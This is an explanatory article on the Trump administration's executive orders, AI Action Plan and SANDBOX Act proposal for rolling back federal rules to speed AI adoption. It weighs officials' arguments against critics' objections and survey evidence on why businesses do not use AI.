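# The Trump administration's case for rolling back federal rules to speed AI adoption

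## The orders, the Action Plan and what they tell agencies to do

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has argued that federal rules slow the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and it has directed agencies to revise or repeal the rules it holds responsible. It set out this policy mainly in a few executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies, and in the AI Action Plan, a policy document the White House released on 23 July 2025. An executive order can change how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot repeal a law that Congress passed.

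### From Order 14110 to Order 14179

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. Agencies issued policies and directives under it, including two memoranda on the government's use and purchase of AI.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists the AI order fifty-ninth among 78 Biden-era actions. Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House of 17 March 2025, which Congress printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), also gives Order 14148 as the source of the revocation. Writers often credit Executive Order 14179 instead, which Trump signed three days after Order 14148. The mistake is easy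 to make because the opening of Order 14179 mentions revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", but the order later refers to Order 14110 as already revoked.

Revoking Order 14110 did not undo what agencies had done under it, so Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a review of those actions. The new order makes it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Three White House officials had to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify any actions that obstructed that policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "consistent with applicable law". An agency that could not finish at once had to grant every exemption the existing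 rules allowed in the meantime. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, had 60 days to revise the two memoranda. The same three officials had 180 days to send the president an action plan.

The review covered only actions taken under Order 14110, so it excluded a medical device rule or a lending rule from 2010, however badly that rule fitted AI. If older, general rules are the real obstacle, changing them requires a different instrument, and the administration produced one eight days later.

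### Kratsios and Sacks

Two of the three officials became the main public advocates of the policy. Michael Kratsios, assistant to the president for science and technology, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates the Action Plan. He still held the post in November 2026, when *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) disputed his account of American research policy.

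David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and Trump fundraiser, has had a less settled position. Trump chose him before the inauguration (Fortune, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*), and Order 14179 refers to his office as the "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". As a special government employee, he could serve no more than 130 days, which he did not serve consecutively. An administration official confirmed in March 2026 that he had left the role (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He and Kratsios now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council consists of volunteer experts from outside the federal government (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*).

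Sacks spoke as a White House official until early 2026 and has since spoken as an outside adviser, though an influential one. CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September 2026, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI as head of a new task force, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

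### Ten repeals for each new regulation

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed on 31 January 2025, applies to federal regulation of every kind and does not mention AI. In it, Trump described federal regulation as an "ever-expanding morass" that restrains growth and the ability to innovate. In his first term, he ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for each new one, and DLA Piper (2025) identified that earlier order as the model for this one. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Launches Massive 10-to-1 Deregulation Initiative*, the earlier policy eliminated five and a half regulations for each one added.

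Under the new order's ten-for-one rule, an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless a law forbids it. The agency must also offset the new regulation's cost by eliminating existing costs from at least ten earlier regulations. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the total cost of everything each agency finalized, including repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero", and OMB's director decided what that meant.

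Starting in fiscal 2026, the director sets a yearly cost allowance for each agency. The allowance may permit some increase in costs or require a cut, and an agency may not exceed it unless a law requires the regulation or the director approves in writing. The director also controls the Unified Regulatory Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, and a regulation missing from that list also needs written approval. These powers give the order much of its practical force because they let OMB stop a costly rule even when the agency has identified the ten rules it must repeal.

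The order defines "regulation" broadly to include "regulations, rules, memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements, and interagency agreements", whether or not the agency adopted them through the formal procedure. A letter explaining how an agency interprets its own rule can therefore count as a regulation. The order exempts regulations on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration matters, and those on an agency's own organization and staff. OMB's director must also exempt regulations that burden the private sector very little, and any that the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy asks the director to exempt.

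On 26 March 2025, agencies received instructions for applying all this from Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the branch of OMB that reviews rules. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), or memorandum M-25-20, kept the wide definition for repeals and narrowed it for new regulations. A new measure counts only if it is final, imposes a cost and is "significant", which roughly means that it has an effect of $100 million or more a year, materially harms some part of the economy, or raises a novel legal or policy question. Any final action that saves money counts as a repeal, significant or not, including cutting a reporting form or revising a rule without repealing it. An agency can even count the withdrawal of a significant rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finished, although it gets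 no cost savings for that.

An invented example shows how the count and the budget interact. Suppose that in 2025 a health agency issues a rule requiring hospitals to log every use of AI in diagnosis, and that compliance costs hospitals $50 million a year from 2025 to 2034. The cost is below $100 million a year, but the rule probably raises a novel policy question, so OIRA could well call it significant. Clark's guidance has agencies convert yearly costs into one present value in 2024 dollars, discounting at 7 percent over the life of the rule. For ten years of $50 million the sum is

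$50 million × (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.07 ≈ $351 million.

Now suppose the agency finds ten old requirements whose removal would save $6 million a year each over the same decade.

| Invented example | Per year | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| New logging rule | $50 million cost | $351 million cost |
| Ten repeals at $6 million each | $60 million saving | $421 million saving |
| Net | $10 million saving | $70 million saving |

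The agency has met the count and covered the cost, but it is unclear whether a net saving of $70 million counts as "significantly less than zero". Clark gave no figure and pointed agencies to their fiscal 2017 savings as a benchmark. The test also applies to an agency's whole year, not to one rule. The budget is harder to meet than "ten-for-one" suggests, because ten repeals saving only $3 million a year each would have left the agency about $140 million short. A single repeal worth $60 million a year would have covered the cost, and the nine others still needed could be trivial, which makes the count easier to meet than it sounds.

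The budget also counts only costs, not benefits. If the logging rule prevented $80 million a year in medical costs, that saving would not count, because OMB has traditionally classed such savings as benefits, not cost reductions. Similarly, when an agency repeals a safety rule, it does not subtract the benefits people lose. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 still requires agencies to weigh benefits and to regulate only where they justify the costs, but even a rule that easily meets that requirement may have to wait for its ten offsets.

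Several of Clark's other answers are relevant to AI. An agency can carry surplus repeals and savings into later years. In his example, ten repeals that save $200 million offset a rule that costs $150 million, and the agency keeps the remaining $50 million for later use. With OMB's agreement, one agency can use another's surplus. A one-time rule that allows a new activity generally counts as deregulatory, and the agency may claim credit for the full value of that activity. A rule that allows an AI product onto a market for the first time could therefore count toward the ten.

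The guidance makes the national security exemption narrower than the order does. The agency must show that security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a formal rule, it must also persuade OIRA that there is "good cause" to skip public comment. For a guidance document, the agency and OIRA must agree that applying the ten-for-one requirement would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. An agency therefore could not impose AI safety requirements without the ten repeals just by citing national security. Emergency rules and rules with a deadline from Congress or a court usually get extra time to find offsets, and OIRA may exempt rules with very small costs.

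The penalty for missing the target is mild. An agency that ends the year short has 30 days to send OMB's director a plan that explains the shortfall and how the agency will catch up. By November 2025 agencies had found the ratio hard to meet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump demands agencies kill regulations faster*.

Order 14192 sets a quota for cutting rules but doesn't specify which ones. Executive Order 14219, of 19 February 2025, gave agencies 60 days to list candidates in several categories. Clark's guidance summarizes one category, which comes close to AI without naming it, as rules that significantly and unjustifiably impede technological innovation.

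### What the Action Plan adds

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, titled "Winning the Race", is the plan that Order 14179 called for. It appeared 181 days after Trump signed the order. Its premise is that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The first of its three parts, on innovation, opens with a section on red tape, which is reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The section makes five recommendations, two on state AI laws and three on federal action.

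The Action Plan directs OSTP to ask businesses and the public which current federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption, and to work with the relevant agencies on "appropriate action". OSTP published the request in September 2025.

The Action Plan recommends that OMB work with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI development or deployment. It cites Order 14192 and copies its list of seven document types in the same sequence: regulations, rules, memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements. This broad definition makes an informal policy statement as much a target as a formal rule. The order's ten-for-one requirement rewards repeals in any field for the compliance costs they save, whereas the plan's recommendation singles out rules by their effect on AI. These tests can select different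 rules, because a rule that costs firms little to obey may still keep an AI product off the market, and an expensive one may have nothing to do with AI.

The remaining federal recommendation calls for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began under the previous administration. The review is meant to ensure that none advances a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The recommendation also calls for a review of all the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, with the aim of changing or setting aside any that would impose such a burden. Both reviews concern enforcement against particular companies rather than rulemaking. Unlike the other four recommendations, this one names no office to lead the work. Its wording is also cautious, in that the government is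 to "seek" changes, which is all it can do with injunctions, since only a court can lift them.

The plan also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and researchers could deploy and test AI tools quickly while sharing their data and results. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable these sandboxes. This would loosen rules only for particular trials.

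### What agencies can and cannot repeal

The Action Plan is not binding by itself. Its instructions all appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and an agency that ignored them would break no law, although its head might have to answer to the president. The executive orders do bind agencies, but each contains a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce it. A company therefore cannot sue under Order 14192 if an agency identifies only six rules to repeal instead of ten.

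How quickly an agency can act on these instructions depends on what it wants to remove. It can usually withdraw a memorandum, policy statement or piece of guidance on its own authority. Repealing a formal rule is harder because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, treats a repeal as a rulemaking in its own right. The agency must normally go through notice and comment, which means publishing the proposed repeal, taking and considering public comments, and giving its reasons before the repeal takes effect. Order 14192 makes OMB's director responsible for ensuring that agencies comply with the act. Clark told agencies that the need for offsets under the quota must not be any part of the rationale for a repeal, so each of the ten must be justified on its own merits. He also warned that a court might strike down a repeal years later, which would upset the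 agency's accounts.

The administration has tried to shorten the procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for good cause, and Morgan Lewis's *Speeding Up Deregulation* notes that an OMB memorandum of October 2025, M-25-36, encourages agencies to use such legal exemptions. It also sets presumptive deadlines of 28 days or fewer for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions. The memorandum lacks the force of law, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, and it cannot widen the exemptions. An agency that skips comment without a good reason risks losing the repeal in court. Morgan Lewis cautioned that agencies would have to weigh speed against the stability of the resulting rules.

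None of these documents can change a statute. Where Congress has required a protection, an agency can change only the details that Congress left to its discretion. Clark conceded that when a law forbids an agency to consider cost in setting a standard, the agency must still set the standard as the law directs and will generally have to find its savings under another law. If the obstacle to an AI product is in the statute itself, an agency can report it to the White House, but only Congress can remove it.

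## Why the administration says federal rules hold back AI

The administration makes four arguments for changing federal rules to speed the use of AI. It says that old rules assume a human is doing the work, and that slow adoption has become the main obstacle to AI's benefits. It also says that existing laws and regulators can handle AI without a new agency, and that heavy regulation now would stifle a young technology and hurt small firms most. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another. Officials also cite competition with China, but the domestic arguments do not depend on it.

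### Rules that assume a human is doing the work

The fullest version of this argument appears in OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Action Plan had ordered. OSTP published it on 26 September 2025 and gave the public a month to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Its premise is that most federal rules predate modern AI and so often assume a human operator.

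OSTP listed five assumptions of this kind:

- A human makes each decision and can document and explain it.
- Legal responsibility rests with a person, or with an identifiable point of decision in an organization.
- A human supervises the work, reviews it or can step in.
- Data rules need not account for the scale at which AI developers collect data or the ways they reuse it in training.
- A product stays the same after testing and certification, or a person delivers the service.

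OSTP gave the example of AI diagnostic tools, which can update continuously, whereas medical device rules are designed for discrete updates by the manufacturer. To take a hypothetical case that OSTP did not give, suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software that looks for tumors in chest scans, based on tests of the January version. The software keeps learning from new scans. By June it may be more accurate overall but worse at spotting one rare tumor, and nobody has tested that version. If the maker must return to the FDA for every significant change, it can either file repeated applications or freeze the software and give up the improvement.

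The other assumptions also cause problems. A doctor may be unable to explain why the software flagged a scan in June that it would have passed in January. If the software misses a tumor, the fault might lie with the maker, the hospital whose scans changed it, or the doctor who relied on it. Privacy rules also limit which patients' scans the software can learn from.

The FDA still needs to know that the June version is safe, so the example supports changing the review rather than dropping it. The maker and the agency could agree in advance what the software may change, how the maker will test each change and what result would force the maker to undo it. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to accept such plans. The mismatch is therefore narrower than the example suggests, although no plan can cover changes that nobody foresaw. OSTP wrote only that applying the existing framework "may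 create challenges", and it named no product that device rules had kept off the market.

The request sorts the barriers to AI into five categories and suggests remedies for three of them.

| Barrier | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A requirement, such as human supervision, does not fit how AI works, but an agency could often meet its goal by applying it flexibly | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programs, conditional approvals, time-limited experiments |
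| Structural incompatibility | The law depends on a human actor, for instance by requiring a human decision-maker, and may leave the agency no flexibility | New legislation or a comprehensive revision of the rules |
| Lack of regulatory clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but firms cannot tell how to comply | Guidance, interpretive rules, sector standards, clearer enforcement priorities |
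| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that stops federal employees from using it on work computers | None stated, though repeal is the obvious one |
| Organizational factors | Staff lack skills, capacity or willingness, or an agency overlooks flexibility it already has | None stated; the request invites suggestions |

The tumor software could fall into any of the first three categories. If the FDA can approve changes in stages, the problem is a mismatch. If a statute required a new application for every change, the problem would be structural. If the maker cannot tell which changes count as significant, it needs guidance. The category determines who can act, and an agency that waives a requirement without the authority to do so will lose in court.

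Only the direct hindrance category clearly calls for repeal, and its one example concerns the government's own staff. OSTP acknowledged that organizational factors are not part of federal rules. Most of the request therefore supports rewriting, waiving or explaining rules, which is slower than repealing them.

### Slow adoption as the bottleneck

In the Action Plan, according to AGORA's copy of the text, the White House identifies the bottleneck for AI as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations, more than a shortage of models or applications. It describes health care as especially slow. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, better models will not deliver the benefits by themselves, and a rule that delays a hospital's purchase can matter as much as one that delays a developer's launch.

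In response, the plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry, supported by trials in regulatory sandboxes. Regulators can use the results to decide whether to change a rule for everyone. The plan also assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency, to convene efforts in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop national standards for AI and measure how much it raises productivity on realistic tasks.

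In September 2025, Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the agencies would run the sandboxes. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he wanted them for individual uses of AI that are prohibited or limited by laws or regulations predating the technology. At the same hearing, Senator Ted Cruz announced a bill that would let a company request a waiver of an obstructive federal rule. The government could grant the waiver for two years under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers.

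Kratsios cited as evidence a pilot program for drone flights that Trump created in his first term. He credited its data with enabling a new Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on flights beyond the operator's line of sight. At the time of the hearing, more than four years after that term ended, the FAA had only proposed the rule. The precedent supports the claim that trials give regulators the evidence they need to rewrite a rule, but it gives little reason to expect them to do so quickly.

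AGORA's copy of the plan lists complex regulations as one of three causes of slow adoption. The other two are that people distrust AI or do not understand it, and that organizations have no clear standards for governing it and reducing its risks. The White House does not rank them. Repealing rules could make the regulations simpler, but it might worsen the other two problems. It would not persuade a doctor who distrusts the software, and it could deepen that distrust if the rule was what reassured the doctor. Someone would also still have to write the missing standards.

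### Existing laws and regulators

A week after the plan came out, Kratsios described the kind of regulation the administration does want. He was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the conversation as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He argued that rules for AI should depend on the sector, the use and the risk. He said the FDA staff who understand medical diagnostics should regulate AI diagnostics, "not some group somewhere else in government". He contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies one law to AI across the economy. He compared his approach to car regulation, where federal officials regulated vehicle safety before cars contained much electronics and learned to regulate the electronics as they arrived.

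Kratsios took the same position before a House subcommittee in January 2026, testifying that developers of AI diagnostics "should continue to be regulated by the FDA" and drone developers by the FAA (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The premise is that AI's risks come mainly from where people use it, so knowledge of medicine or aviation matters more than knowledge of AI. That is persuasive for a diagnostic tool but less so for a general-purpose model that people use in every sector, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

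The argument also depends on regulators being able to keep up. Kratsios himself raised the objection at CSIS that they might not, and replied that they have the capacity, will improve with time and should learn from industry. He gave no figures for staff or expertise.

Sacks defended existing law at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026. "There's already, I think, a thicket of laws that apply to AI," he said, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. He argued that these laws make a new regulatory body unnecessary. He listed laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy, defective products, copyright and non-consensual imagery, according to *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He was open to further transparency requirements, disclosures and audits. But he opposed an "FDA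 for AI" that would approve models before release, because medicines can take years to win approval while AI companies introduce new models every two months.

The ministers at Chapel Hill endorsed a similar approach in the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which cover new technologies in general. The principles aim to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate", write new rules that "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections", and update requirements that are "no longer appropriately calibrated to deployed technologies". Each country can still make its own policy and apply the principles flexibly. The principles are good evidence that the administration found diplomatic support for its position, but not that sector regulation works better than the alternatives.

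Kratsios wrote in answer to a senator's question about scams that "AI is not exempt from consumer protection laws," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. But those laws protect people only if someone enforces them, and the Action Plan's review of Federal Trade Commission cases is meant to remove theories of liability that unduly burden AI. The review could be compatible with his assurance if it removes only weak theories. The more it removes, though, the less the administration can rely on consumer law as a reason not to write new rules.

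### Timing and the cost to small firms

The White House also objects to regulating too soon, writing in the Action Plan that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." In its view, nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, and bad ones would do damage long before anyone corrected them. Sacks told the G20 that governments could regulate products after the products had succeeded and their effects were clearer, IANS reported. He credited Silicon Valley's success to "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build a product without first asking the federal government, and doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have gotten through an approval process.

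The badly fitting rules in OSTP's request are the best support for this view, because the people who wrote them could not foresee AI either. Kratsios gave a newer example at CSIS, noting that Europeans began work on the AI Act before large language models became what they are today.

However, waiting to regulate works best when people can repair the harm they discover late. They can recover from a bad shopping recommendation, but often not from a missed tumor. The administration also wants organizations to adopt AI quickly, and the faster they do, the sooner "this early stage" will no longer be a reason to wait.

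Sacks favors product liability lawsuits over advance approval. In September 2026, he told the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to stop seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has an advantage because a court can judge a harm that no regulator predicted. But OSTP lists liability among the areas where existing law assumes a human actor. If courts struggle to assign responsibility for a system that changes after sale, liability will restrain its maker less than Sacks expects.

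Officials add that compliance is hardest on small companies. Kratsios has made this point mainly about state laws, telling the House subcommittee that large technology companies are best able to handle a patchwork of rules. But even a single federal rule can impose a fixed cost. A $500,000 compliance bill is 5 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 million in annual sales and 0.005 percent for a firm with $10 billion. The International Center for Law & Economics' *OSTP AI Comments 2025* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prescriptive regulation generally, describing the fixed costs of legal review and documentation as a barrier to entry.

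This argument seems to conflict with the Action Plan's claim that large, established organizations are the slow adopters. If compliance costs were the main obstacle to using AI, the largest firms should be the least affected. The two claims are compatible if small developers cannot afford to prove that their products comply and large hospitals or banks will not buy them without that proof. In that case, a clear standard that small developers could meet cheaply might help both groups more than repeal.

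### Whether the arguments fit together

The administration's documents differ in how much deregulation they want. The Action Plan refers to "red tape" and "onerous" rules. Two months later, OSTP wrote that realizing AI's benefits "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and requires policy frameworks, which help build the public trust that speeds adoption. Kratsios (2026) combined the two aims in his written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, saying the request was meant to relieve innovators of "undue regulatory burdens" and to produce frameworks that "safeguard the public interest".

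Repealing some rules is logically compatible with clarifying others, but the two conflict in practice. Guidance that imposes significant costs can count as a new regulation under the ten-for-one rule, which gives an agency a reason not to issue the clarifications OSTP wants.

The administration relies on the same sector rules it calls outdated. Kratsios wants the FDA to keep regulating AI diagnostics, but his office cites them as an example of where old rules fail. Sacks opposes an "FDA for AI" because he says approval is too slow for products that change every few months. That objection applies equally to the actual FDA when it reviews software that keeps learning.

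The administration's best answer is to keep each rule's goal but change its requirements. OSTP asked which rules contain unnecessary barriers "even if the core policy objectives remain valid". Kratsios told senators that American regulators have a long history of updating their rules for new technologies. The ministers in Chapel Hill favored standards that "allow regulatory goals to be met through different technical approaches". On this view, the FDA would still require a diagnostic tool to be safe and effective, but it would use its expertise to judge how the tool performs over time instead of approving one fixed version.

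This resolves much of the tension, but sometimes the human element is itself the goal. When a law requires a lender to tell rejected applicants why it turned them down, the law's purpose is to secure that explanation, and a more accurate model that cannot provide one does not meet it. OSTP's category of structural incompatibility covers some of these cases, but that label does not settle whether the law or the product should change.

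The other limit is measurement, because an agency that replaces a procedure with a test of results may have nothing adequate to rely on until good tests exist. Kratsios told the Senate subcommittee that the field of AI evaluation was "certainly not advanced enough", and he wanted NIST to do the underlying science. A congressman told him in January 2026 that NIST had lost 400 staff the year before, according to IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association.

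The administration also has not measured how much AI use federal rules prevent. OSTP's request, the Action Plan's sections on red tape and adoption, and Kratsios's written testimony to the House contain no estimate. The Carolina Principles urge governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" but do not quantify it. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered agencies to start removing barriers to AI, OSTP's first question in its request to the public was which AI activities federal rules were inhibiting or delaying.

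## Whether federal rules are what slows adoption

Critics of the administration's policy say that people hold back from AI because they distrust it, and that federal rules are among the few reasons they have to trust it. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told OSTP that innovation suffers from "public distrust born from unregulated harms", not from sensible safeguards. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the group regards older statutes as the only real protection for people wrongly denied a loan or a job by an AI system. It opposed letting any agency suspend or weaken these laws to allow AI experiments.

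The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OSTP to withdraw its request for information. OSTP had observed that most federal rules predate modern AI, and EPIC took this as an argument for more protection. EPIC also said that loosening the rules now would penalize companies that had spent money to comply with them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2025) was milder, welcoming the effort to modernize rules but opposing the weakening of any that protect civil rights. That position leaves room for the clearer guidance OSTP had suggested.

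Pew surveys have repeatedly found that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI. It is less clear that this concern keeps people from using it. A November 2025 survey cited in a Federal Reserve (2026) note found that 41 percent of the labor force used generative AI. Public distrust extends to both industry and government, so it does not support only the case for more rules. In a Pew survey cited by Public Citizen, 59 percent of adults doubted that industry would act responsibly, and 62 percent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

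Public Citizen also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and other American AI companies had reached record valuations under the existing rules. That is a fair reply to the claim that those rules prevent companies from building AI, but it is little evidence about adoption, because a hospital can be slow to buy AI even when the company selling it is very valuable.

### The SANDBOX Act

Critics have used some of their harshest language against Senator Ted Cruz's waiver bill, which he introduced on 10 September 2025. Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The bill had not become law as of February 2026, according to AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*.

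The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would require OSTP's director to run a program through which companies could apply for waivers from federal rules. The director would forward each application to the agency that enforces the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway.

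The director could also propose waivers without a company asking. If an agency refused a proposed waiver, the director would write a statement answering its concerns and decide whether that statement was good enough. Any company could apply to use the resulting waiver. Companies could renew the two-year waivers up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach.

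The claim that these waivers would reach far beyond AI rests on the bill's definitions. They cover almost any federal rule or guidance document, including rules that Congress expressly told an agency to write. They also cover any "business model or production method" that uses AI even in part. Under the bill, for example, a meatpacker that used AI to schedule its production line could ask for a waiver of a rule on workplace injuries, though the agency might well refuse.

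The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer, environmental and other groups, told congressional leaders that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation" covering an AI company. That overstates the bill's reach, since its definition covers rules and guidance but leaves statutes in place. The coalition objected more convincingly that applicants would write the first assessment of their own risks and that agencies would have to consult industry and technical experts but not the people at risk. The bill also defines risk narrowly. Agencies would weigh dangers to health and safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and "economic damage", which here means physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The bill does not list discrimination or pollution as separate risks.

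Supporters of Cruz's bill can point to its protections. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, consumers could still sue for damages, and the director could revoke a waiver from a company that broke its terms. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the bill would give developers room to create while reducing risks to health and consumers.

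Some critics of the SANDBOX Act support sandboxes. Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, a National Taxpayers Union paper, argued that a sandbox should help regulators learn how new products interact with their rules. He thought the bill focused too much on creating jobs, gave the White House too much control, allowed waivers that were too broad and too long, and lacked an adequate way to turn the lessons into wider reform. The bill has OSTP send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, with a fast track for voting on them, but it does not require the agencies that know the rules best to study the results and rewrite them. Nabil's objection is more useful here than the charge that the bill is a Trojan horse, because it suggests how to fix the bill.

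### The rules that supporters name

OSTP's request invited businesses to identify federal rules that block AI. *White House OSTP AI Deregulation Public Comment Period Ends* (2025) reports that the docket held only 243 comments shortly before it closed, compared with 10,067 responses to the earlier request about the Action Plan. The best-documented examples of rules blocking AI concern vehicles and lending.

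TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a rule on stopped trucks. When a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, other than for normal traffic, someone must set out warning devices such as reflective triangles in three places within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which develop self-driving vehicles, asked the trucking regulator to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. By October 2025 the regulator had granted a temporary waiver with conditions. The rule is close to an ideal example for the administration, because its purpose is to warn other motorists and a beacon might do that as well as a triangle.

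A second example comes from *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025). Federal vehicle standards require a foot control for the brakes, which makes no sense in a car without a driver. Manufacturers can seek an exemption if their design is at least as safe. General Motors applied for one in January 2018, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took 15 months to ask for public comments. It had still not decided when the company withdrew the application in 2020. The slow exemption process was as much an obstacle as the standard itself, and a faster process would have helped without any repeal.

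Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says this limits the use of complex models whose outputs lenders cannot easily interpret. The act does not ban such models. According to Fruits and his colleagues, a lender can give them up, construct an explanation after the decision, or pay for tools that explain it. They argue that none of these options directly advances the law's goal of fair approval rates across groups.

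But a stated reason for denying credit also helps the applicant. Someone rejected because of an error in their credit file can correct it if they know the reason, and statistics on approval rates would not help them do that. The Chamber wants a safe harbor for lenders that govern their models well internally. That would preserve this benefit only if applicants still learned the true reason.

All these commenters have interests in the outcome. The Chamber lobbies for businesses, and TechNet represents technology executives whose companies would gain from lighter rules. The International Center for Law & Economics disclosed funding from firms on both sides of the issues it covers. The critics also have interests, since the coalition against the SANDBOX Act includes unions whose members rely on workplace rules.

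The supporters' own comments also weaken the claim that federal rules are the main problem. TechNet wrote that in many sectors the primary barrier is "not a specific rule" but uncertainty about how existing rules apply. The Chamber listed conflicting state laws among the most pressing barriers. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, wrote mainly about state laws and named no federal rule still in force that prevents a particular use of AI.

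The Chamber and TechNet also both asked for more technical expertise inside agencies, which repealing rules would not supply. They disagreed about NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. TechNet wanted every agency to recognize it as a sign of due care, while the Chamber wanted NIST to revise it because state lawmakers were treating it as a regulatory baseline.

Federal rules most clearly slow AI adoption within the government. The Chamber reported that vendors wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department to approve the security of cloud products and AI models. Adding AI to software that civilian agencies already use often triggers a full new security certification. These delays do little to explain why a private firm would not use AI.

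### Why firms do not use AI

The main official source on business adoption of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which excludes farms and businesses without employees. Its latest set of extra questions on AI ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The bureau sampled about 1.2 million businesses, and about 117,000 responded, or around 10 percent. The survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 32 percent when larger employers count for more.

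*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the extra questions asked firms without AI why they did not use it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses in the state that did not plan to adopt AI said it was "not applicable" to them. The second most common reason was not knowing what AI could do. The Independent Tribune reported that the state's results closely track the national ones.

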